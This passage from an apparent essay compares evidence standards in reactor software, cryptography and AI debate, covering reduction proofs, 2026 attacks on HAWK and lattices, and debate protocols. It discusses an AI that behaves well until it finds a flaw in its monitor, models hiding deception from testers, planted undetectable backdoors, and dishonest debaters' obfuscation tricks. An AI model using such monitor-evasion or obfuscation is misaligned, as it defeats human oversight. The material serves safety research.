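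Test statistics carry over less well to language models. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating safety-critical software, says they require exactly the same program throughout, exactly the same operating conditions as in future use, and an oracle that misses no failures. The chapter argues that relaxing these conditions even slightly is unsafe, because a small change in a program's inputs can greatly change its behaviour. Reactor software can come close to meeting the conditions, since the program stays fixed and the physics of a reactor does not change. A developer can freeze a language model too, but its users will ask new questions, connect it to new tools, and change their requests once they learn what it can do.

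An AI system can also be used far more often than a reactor protection system. A reactor that needs its protection system once a year, with a failure probability of two in 100,000, will go 50,000 years between failures on average. A plan reviewer with the same failure probability that answers 10,000 questions a day will fail once every five days on average. Running more tests is much easier for AI, and 46,000 questions is not a large evaluation for a language model, but more tests can reduce only part of the doubt.

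Littlewood and Rushby's product looks attractive for AI because developers already put monitors around models they do not fully trust, but it applies only if the monitor might be perfect. That is believable for a short program that blocks all payments above some limit, but not for a second language model that looks for dishonest answers, because nobody can write a full specification of that model's job. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) extends the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect", but a language model is not close to that either.

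Even with a very simple monitor, the multiplication is valid only if there is no adversary. Unlike a reactor, a capable AI system might look for flaws in its monitor and behave well until it found one. The monitor's imperfection would then cause the AI's misbehaviour, so the two would no longer be independent. The bound could rise from pA × pB to pB alone, however well the AI had behaved in earlier tests. With Littlewood and Rushby's figures, and leaving C aside, that is a change from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

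## Cryptography: conditional proofs and a record of failed attacks

Cryptographers assume that an attacker will look for whatever weakness their tests missed, so tests cannot show that an encryption scheme is secure. They cannot fully prove it secure either, because nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind modern encryption are hard. They therefore give a conditional proof, called a *security reduction*, that anyone who can break the scheme can also solve one of these problems. The belief that the problem is hard, called the *hardness assumption*, comes mostly from years in which capable people tried to solve it and failed. In 2026, some of this empirical evidence turned out to be weaker than experts had thought.

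### A reduction, step by step

Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has a reduction short enough to follow by hand. The owner picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, N. The sender writes the message as a number, squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. The owner can undo this with the primes. An attacker without the primes must find a number whose square leaves the right remainder, and anyone who can do that can also find the primes.

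Take N = 77, and pretend that we don't know its factors.

1. Pick a number at random, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77.
2. Give 23 to the attacker, who returns a number whose square leaves the same remainder. There are four: 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. Subtract our number from the attacker's. If the attacker returned 45, the difference is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. An answer of 32 would reveal the other, 11.

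The attacker sees only 23 and cannot tell which of the four numbers we started from, so the answer helps us factor N half the time. The chance that twenty rounds all fail is less than one in a million. Finding a common divisor is quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits, so if factoring N is infeasible, recovering Rabin's messages is too.

Cryptographers think factoring is hard because nobody has found a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it quickly, so governments and companies are moving to *post-quantum* schemes built on other problems.

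The proof also depends on a formal model of the attacker, who in this case sees only encrypted messages. If the owner instead decrypts whatever arrives and lets the sender see the result, an attacker can send 23, get 45 back and work out the primes as above. The reduction is correct and factoring is still hard, but the model omits something that real attackers can do.

### The dispute over "provable security"

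Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, first circulated in 2004, that theorems of this kind often mislead the people who rely on them. One of their examples was OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it with a proof in 1994, and it entered industry standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof that nobody could close in general, but other researchers soon found a different proof that the scheme was secure in the case people used.

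Koblitz and Menezes also complained that reductions can lose a lot of strength. Suppose solving the underlying problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, and the reduction turns an attack of T steps into a solution of 2⁴⁰ × T steps. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps, although a user may well think it rules out all attacks of fewer than 2¹²⁸.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that their critique had basic philosophical flaws and misunderstood what the theory was for. Ivan Damgård's *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007) was milder and urged both theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a security theorem means in practice.

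This dispute was about how much the theorems add to a record of failed attacks. Nobody denied that the theorems are conditional. They clearly let analysts focus for years on a single problem instead of dividing their time among all the schemes that depend on it. But if that problem turns out to be easy, all those schemes lose their support together.

Later events supported the warning about faulty proofs. OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating data, was published with a security proof in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge messages. The underlying cipher was sound, but the reduction contained an error. Fourteen years without a known attack had been weak evidence of security, perhaps because the proof discouraged people from looking for one.

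### SIKE and HAWK

The US standards agency, NIST, has run a public competition for post-quantum schemes since 2016 and invites anyone to attack the candidates. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round in July 2022. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

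SIKE's hardness assumption had failed. Its designers had relied on a special case of an older problem, in which the public key reveals some extra information. The older problem still looks hard, but its record of failed attacks did not carry over to the special case. Christophe Petit had given a warning in 2017 by showing that the extra information weakened some variants of the design. The attack that broke SIKE used a theorem published in 1997, from an area of geometry that few cryptographers knew well.

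HAWK, another candidate, is a digital signature scheme. According to the newsletter Qtonic Quantum, it had been open to attempts to break it since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review by the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK. The model worked with a human researcher and took about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the scheme within a day of the attack's publication in July.

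The estimated work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the smallest version, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, and from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the two larger ones. For the middle version, that is a reduction by a factor of about four trillion, though attacking either of the larger versions is still impractical. CyberScoop described the result as halving HAWK's effective key strength, so that keys would need to double in size, which would make the scheme much less appealing. By these estimates, the loss is somewhat smaller, between 28% and 41% of the exponent.

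The work required by the attack on HAWK still grows exponentially with key size, as assumed. But the attack showed that the assumed rate of growth was wrong, and designers need that rate to choose a key size.

### The refutations of October 2026

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, use the same approach to explain why some algorithms never seem to improve. They prove that a faster method for one problem would give a faster method for another, which people have long tried and failed to solve faster.

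Two of their best-known hypotheses concerned 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths means finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps. The hypotheses were that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both with an algorithm that Claude had discovered, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent would save less than 2% of the work in 3SUM even without the new method's extra overhead, which is enormous.

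Some of the evidence for these hypotheses was a set of proofs that any 3SUM algorithm needs about n² steps if it relies only on a certain simple kind of comparison, involving three of the numbers at a time. Those proofs don't apply to the new algorithm, because it multiplies matrices. There was already a sign that three-number comparisons were too narrow a model, since little more than n comparisons are enough when each can involve six numbers.

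Theorists had also proved that 3SUM and shortest paths both reduce to a third problem, which is about finding triangles in a network. Many came to regard the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field, since a fast method for it would make both of the others easier. A fast method for one version of it then refuted both hypotheses at once, using a technique that researchers working on all these problems had missed. Someone who had given each hypothesis a 5% chance of being false, and treated the two as independent, would have put the chance that the triangle problem was easy at no more than one in 400. The reductions were correct, but as Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out, a reduction meant to show that a problem is hard becomes an algorithm if the problem turns out to be easy.

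Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It held that for some c > 0, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to n × log log n/√(log n), which eventually drops below cn for any c > 0. The exponent per variable falls very slowly, by about 11% as n goes from a million to a trillion.

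*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that refuting the hypothesis also refutes SETH, a stronger version that implies it. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed one or the other and have lost that support, though they may still be true. The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and whether P equals NP remains open. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow adds that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use for such problems in practice.

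### How much a failed search is worth

Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, had drafted a note two years earlier on why people believed these hypotheses, and published it in the post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first reason for each was that many people had worked on the problem without success. Gasarch had a further reason to believe that P differs from NP, since a fast method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. He had no comparable reason to believe the 3SUM hypothesis.

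The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a failed search supports the claim that a scheme has no practical attack. Suppose that if there were such an attack, the people searching would have found it by now with probability d. They are certain to find nothing if the claim is true, and find nothing with probability 1 − d if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/(1 − d), so a failed search is stronger evidence when the searchers are better at finding attacks.

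Suppose an assessor starts at even odds and puts d at 0.95 for years of expert review. The ratio is then 20, and confidence in the scheme rises to 95%. The assessor later learns that an AI model took 60 hours to find a serious weakness in a similar scheme that experts had reviewed for years, and lowers d to 0.6. The ratio drops to 2.5 and confidence to 71%, although nobody has found anything wrong with the scheme itself. Now suppose the same model examines the scheme and finds nothing, and that it would have caught 80% of the attacks that people miss. The ratio rises fivefold to 12.5, and confidence recovers to 93%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a better searcher can first weaken the evidence from past failed attacks, then strengthen it by failing to find an attack too.

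A record of failed attacks also doesn't show how close anyone came. By 2023, Vassilevska Williams and a student, Shyan Akmal, had tried essentially the approach that later succeeded on 3SUM and shortest paths, but they used different algebraic formulas and put it aside. After the refutation, Vassilevska Williams gave Akmal's old notes and a 1982 paper containing the right formula to two Claude models that were already publicly available. Each model was run once with these materials and found the key algorithm in little more than an hour. Without the notes, each failed three times at the first step.

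Such records still have some value. Of the four favourite assumptions Gasarch counts, three were disproved and one, the Unique Games Conjecture, was recently proved true, but four well-known cases are not a fair sample. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, a forecast that held for ten years.

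Experts have also been too confident that a problem was easy. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were extremely confident that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is 9/4.

### Reassessing lattice cryptography

The hardest test of how to update came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published results on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties that make them efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure and treat structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones. Much of the record of failed attacks therefore did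 not test the structure.

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that does exploit the structure. For some structured-lattice problems, it shows that security would grow much more slowly with size than cryptographers had believed. A panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had seen the work two weeks earlier and published its verdict the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) separates the evidence into parts that had previously gone together:

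- **The standards as people use them.** The new attack costs vastly more than the best old ones. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.
- **Structured lattices at larger sizes.** The assumption about how their quantum security grows has failed for one way of enlarging them. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels in a different way, by adding more components of a fixed size. The panel expects the attack to improve, and does not know whether improvements will reach the standards.
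- **Unstructured lattices.** Anthropic looked for better attacks on the mainstream schemes and found none, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. The panel counts this as "meaningful evidence" for their security.

In judging unstructured lattices, the panel gives real weight to a failed search for attacks because Anthropic's model had just succeeded against related systems. How much weight the failure deserves depends on how hard the model tried, so the panel asks AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that take only slightly less than exponential time. These attacks use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a result about an abstract problem that was applied to cryptography within weeks.

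NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up the move to post-quantum schemes, and said cryptographers should urgently re-evaluate their projections given what AI can now do. Although the post-quantum schemes have just come under new doubt, a far smaller quantum computer would break the systems they replace. Ryan likewise advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, while experts reassess how strong the keys are.

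The panel also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. This is another two-legged argument, and it works only to the extent that the foundations are separate. Two schemes based on structured lattices would share the assumption now in doubt. Classic McEliece rests on a different problem, but Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing cryptography, reports that in August 2026 researchers found a way to distinguish the scheme's public keys from random noise, with no immediate effect on its security.

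### The assumptions in alignment proofs

Alignment theorems mostly rest on different assumptions, such as that training comes close to optimal play, that a judge's errors are bounded or, for debate, that the participants have limited computation. The main debate theorems do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths, so the refutations do not affect them.

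Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. If that cryptographic assumption failed, the theorem would no longer rule out finding such backdoors by testing.

Cryptography's use of failed searches as evidence is the part of its experience that applies most directly to AI. When a developer reports that testers spent months trying to make a model deceive them and could not, the likelihood ratio is again 1/(1 − d), where d is the chance that they would have succeeded if the model were capable of deceiving them. Each new generation of cryptographers can search for flaws in the same scheme, but AI developers often replace the model between searches, and the new model may be better at hiding deception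 as well as at finding it.

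## AI debate: the theorems and the human experiments that changed them

People testing an AI system that knows more than they do may not recognise a wrong answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to expose one another's errors, and supported the idea with a theorem. Debates between people then showed that the theorem assumed too much of the debaters. A second theorem, published in 2025, drops the requirement that debaters find every error but adds new conditions.

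### The game and the 2018 theorem

Two copies of an AI system, Alice and Bob, see the same question. Each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements about the question. A human judge then decides which of them said the most useful true things, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The debates are only for training. Afterwards, a developer can ask the system a question and use its opening answer without running a debate.

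Each debate follows a single line of argument. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Neither can switch to another topic, such as the beaches, without conceding the point about the passport. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

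For their theorem, they replaced the human judge with a *polynomial-time* algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. Alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one debater to propose a proof, it can settle any question whose "yes" answers have short proofs. If a second debater can object, the first can reply, and so on for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponentially many steps.

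The proof is two lines long because complexity theorists already knew how to turn any PSPACE question into a game. The game has a polynomial number of moves and a final position that is easy to score, and the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. If the judge scores the final position and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can tell the answer from who wins.

Counting primes is an example of a debate in which the judge has little to do. Suppose Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and says there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob says the first count is wrong. Alice then claims three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob disputes the second count. They continue until Alice is defending a claim about a single number, such as that 9 is prime, and the judge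 checks only that claim. Debating a count of the primes among all numbers of up to 100 digits takes about 330 rounds.

Each time, Bob must know which half contains the false count. The theorem guarantees this by assuming *optimal play*, with no limit on how much either debater can compute. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal players would also be honest, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". They also knew of no theory explaining why training a system against itself should settle on optimal play.

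Irving and colleagues' only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw just six pixels. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest program won 88.9% of these debates. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest program won 85.2% of debates. The dishonest program had to name its digit in advance. When it could change its digit during the game, the honest program's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

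These results show that debate can help a weak judge, but they provide little evidence about weak debaters. Neither program could misreport a pixel's value, and both played close to optimally because they could try thousands of continuations and consult the judge on each.

### Debates between people

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in ordinary language, but human experts could stand in for them. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that their team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The team reasoned that if debate could not reward human experts for giving helpful answers, it would probably not work on an AI with superhuman expertise either.

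The debaters were team members and contractors. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that worked. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require conceptual understanding but little mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They chose this high threshold because a small improvement over unaided judges would not have shown the systematic advantage they wanted honesty to have.

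At first the debaters wrote statements of up to 350 characters, and workers hired online judged the transcripts, often in a hurry. The team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, and some of these judges spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. From then on, the team mostly debated internally, in quick cycles. They held some debates, identified how the dishonest side was winning, changed the rules to prevent it, and started again. The table lists some of the results from Barnes and colleagues and from a later report, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*.

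| What the dishonest debater did | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and drew attention away from weak points | Each round ends with the choice of one disputed claim, and the next round is only about that claim |
| Made claims that were each true but misleading together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Used a vague phrase and changed its meaning later | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
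| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater must give up a little of its score to choose the next topic |
| Claimed 99.99% confidence where 98% was right, and so won 98% of the time | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

The third trick, switching between two meanings of a term, took the most work to stop. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a bubble in an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but their displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater switched to whichever meaning was not under attack, and the honest side could not explain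 this in the few words available. The liar in the digit experiment had gained an advantage in much the same way when it did not have to commit to a digit.

In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the original statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose whichever meaning has become convenient. Because people can't be copied the way AI systems can, when an answer surprised the other side, the human debaters went back to where the phrase first appeared and replayed the debate from there. The new rule also led to a stronger theorem, that optimal play with cross-examination can settle questions in NEXP, a larger class where even the proof of an answer may be exponentially long.

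### Obfuscated arguments

One problem remained after every change to the rules. Barnes first encountered it while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. Without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirted further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake in it.

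In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often deliberately make an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. The honest debater knows there is a mistake somewhere but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and that the judge would not be able to tell it from an honest one.

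They give a method in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first claim is. Exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. Defending each claim the same way, with a new statement that is equally likely to be true or false, gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest debater who picks one at random has less than a one in 1,000 chance of finding the false one.

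Prime numbers provide a more natural example, because you can show that a number has factors without finding any. By Fermat's little theorem, if an odd number p is prime, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. But 2⁷⁶ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, so 77 is not prime. This calculation does not use the factors 7 and 11. A better version of the test, called Miller–Rabin, works even on numbers too large for anyone to factor.

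Now suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, has no prime factors smaller than itself. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a prime factor. Bob can run the test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. If he could always tell, about 1,000 such choices would lead him to the smaller prime, and he would have factored the number. Instead, he has to guess each time Alice splits a range. When the debate reaches a range small enough for the judge to check, that range almost certainly contains no factor, and Alice wins.

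Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find but a flaw in the proof behind his test would be easy to find, so Alice's failure to find one is evidence that the proof is right. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and one mistaken step could invalidate the whole argument. In two honest arguments they mapped out, less than half of the argument took about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

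The 2018 theorem is still correct, because debaters with unlimited computing power can find any flaw. Applying it in practice meant assuming that real debaters would come close enough to this ideal, perhaps through clever shortcuts. Barnes and Christiano now thought this "overly optimistic". They argued that with limited debaters, one can trust only conclusions that a debater has the resources to verify in full. But debaters who can do that might as well write out their whole arguments for the judge's side to check.

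This finding rests on a few good examples, which are enough to show that honest debaters can lose but not how often they would. Barnes and Christiano published no win rates, and the people who built the deceptive arguments were part of the project. A reader who asked whether other experts could find the flaws was told that the team had not checked this systematically.

### Prover-estimator debate

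In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can win if the debaters write out their arguments in full. But writing them out gives up the main attraction of debate, which is that the judge and debaters look at only a small part of a large argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) restored this advantage but gave Bob an easier job. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the mistake.

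Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims that support her answer. Bob gives each one a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
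3. Alice bets that Bob's estimate for the claim under debate was too high, too low or about right. The rules compare it with what his estimates for the subclaims imply. If they differ, she wins the difference if she has the direction right and loses it if she has it wrong.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim under debate, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for higher stakes.
5. In the last round a human answers the remaining question, and the rules compare Bob's estimate with that answer.

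Whatever Alice wins, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice's answer is false and rests on ten subclaims, all of which would have to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. Alice chooses one, and to keep things simple, suppose the human checks it straight away. It will be true nine times out of ten. If Alice bets that 0.9 is too low, she wins 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is

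0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If she bets that 0.9 is too high, the signs reverse and the average is again zero. If she says it is about right, she wins nothing. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to pick a subclaim to dispute, and Alice would have won nine debates out of ten.

Bob's probabilities also have to be consistent. Ten independent subclaims with a probability of 0.9 each would all be true 35% of the time, so if Bob has said that Alice's answer is certainly false, she can profit by betting that his estimate was too low. His probabilities can therefore depend on earlier subclaims. He gives the first subclaim 9/10, the second 8/9 if the first is true, the third 7/8 if the first two are true, and so on, until the tenth has no chance of being true if the other nine are. Each subclaim still has a 0.9 chance overall, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. Barnes and Christiano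 had introduced the same kind of conditional estimate for human debaters.

Alice gains if she knows something Bob does not. If she were sure the third subclaim was true, she could choose it every time, bet that Bob's 0.9 was too low and win 0.1. If Bob knew this too, he would give that subclaim a probability of 1 and the other nine 8/9 each, and her advantage would disappear.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob always exists. Their procedure starts by giving all combinations of answers equal probability. Whenever Alice could find a profitable pattern of bets, it adjusts Bob's probabilities to remove the profit. The number of adjustments is limited, so Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. However, the bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, and for ten subclaims the exponential factor alone is over a million.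 The procedure also requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training has to find such a Bob some other way.

In both halves of the theorem, d is the number of rounds and ρ is the factor by which the stakes rise each round.

- *Soundness* limits what Alice can gain by lying. If she answers a share c of questions correctly, the best Bob of moderate size can hold her average reward to c/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus an error that he can shrink by computing more.
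- *Completeness* protects an honest Alice. If she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can secure 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful.

If Alice lies on a tenth of questions, she therefore loses about a tenth of her reward, so she will answer nearly all questions correctly if training finds the best strategies. But this holds only on average, and she could save her few lies for the questions with the highest stakes.

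### The price of stability

Bob's defence against obfuscated arguments also works against some honest ones. Suppose Alice's answer and all ten subclaims are true, but Bob says the answer is false and gives the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the answer but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so Alice wins 0.1 whichever subclaim she chooses. The stakes have to be at least ten times higher on the subclaim than on the answer for her win to outweigh what Bob gained by lying about the answer.

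Now suppose the answer depends on a majority vote among nine pieces of evidence, all of which support it. To overturn the vote, Bob has to claim that at least five are wrong at once. If he is off by 0.1 on each, his errors total 0.9, and he can lower the answer's probability by at most 0.9/5 = 0.18. The stakes then need to rise by a factor of only 1.8.

An argument is *stable* if small errors about its parts can cause only small errors about its conclusion, and ρ measures how much such errors can grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that, for a debate of d rounds, the number of debates needed before training produces a useful signal grows in proportion to ρᵈ. Over five rounds, ρᵈ is about 19 for the nine-way votes and 100,000 for arguments in which all ten subclaims have to be true. The second figure is no better than the one for letting Bob pick subclaims at random under the old rules.

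In a footnote to the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong, and they give a corrected one. They also thank Lean, a program that checks proofs, for not accepting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions.

A year earlier, Barnes had raised a different objection in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a plain-language summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think the protocol solved the examples from the human debates. Trusting no argument is always safe, but the problem in those debates was to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are equally long and delicate. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that their result leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes seems to be right about what the theorem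 achieves. It removes the reward for obfuscation, but many of the true answers that the 2018 theorem promised are still out of reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest recovering some of them by requiring machine-checked proofs for exact mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for claims that rest on less precise evidence.

### What experiments could show

Simply comparing judges' accuracy with and without debate could miss all this. Irving wrote in the same discussion that later experiments had too little statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would prefer to have well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate, and to test whether they get the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

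Researchers can test for stability on questions whose answers they know. They could have an honest prover write out its argument, slightly lower the probability of each step and see how far the conclusion moves. If true answers often depended on such small changes, the protocol would be less useful but no less safe, because soundness does not require stability. Judges in the physics debates needed 99% confidence, which is already some evidence against stability, although Barnes thinks the honest debaters could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, suggests asking whether a textbook used one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof, so they would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

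If a developer gets stability by taking a vote among many pieces of evidence, safety depends on those pieces being independent, and the protocol doesn't check that they are. One misunderstanding could make nine pieces of evidence fail together, just as it could undermine both the proof and the test campaign in Littlewood and Wright's case. Researchers could test for independence by counting how often the pieces are wrong together on questions with known answers. If this happens much more often than chance would predict, it would count against the assumption.

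*Provability* means that Alice knows the answer to every subclaim in her own argument. This is easy to test by asking a fresh copy of the model about each subclaim. A model that often got the main question right but the subclaims wrong would fail, which would again make debate less useful. Barnes doubts that everything a model knows will have a suitable argument, and mentions Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translated text. Such a model might translate well and still have no argument that a person could check.

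The safety half of the theorem requires that Bob knows what Alice knows. Irving says this should hold if both are the same model, and expects the argument to fail if Alice is much stronger or very different. A direct test would be to train Alice to defend false answers and record her bets. If she still profited from those bets after Bob was trained further, that would be strong evidence against soundness in practice.

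It is harder to establish that training has reached an *approximate equilibrium*, where Bob's replies to Alice are nearly the best possible and Alice has adapted to them. Irving and colleagues described in 2018 how training might cycle instead. Both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. To test the result, experimenters could freeze Alice and train new Bobs against her. If a new Bob sharply reduced her reward, the original pair had not reached equilibrium. If none did, that would be the same kind of evidence as cryptographers' failed attacks, though weaker if exploration hacking had limited what the new Bobs learned.

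Finally, the theorem assumes that the human's answer in the final round is correct. Researchers can measure how often judges are wrong on questions with known answers, but a low average error rate is not enough, because Alice chooses which questions reach the judge. If judges are wrong about one question in a hundred and Alice can tell which, she can steer every debate she needs to win towards those questions. Errors that follow a pattern she could learn would be the most worrying result. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, gave the example of judges who always rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Irving replied that a systematic bias like this could make the answers unsafe even before the debate rules are applied. He was especially concerned about plans to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems that do safety research, since "people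 love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

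## AI debate: a safety argument built on a theorem, and its tests on language models

A theorem about debate does not show that a particular system trained by debate can be trusted. A month before the prover-estimator theorem appeared, a UK AISI team that included Irving described what else a developer would need. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), outlines a safety case for a hypothetical AI system and marks where evidence is missing. The team did not think anyone could yet use it to make a strong argument. In 2026 several teams trained or tested language models as debaters, and their results give some idea of how hard the gaps will be to fill.

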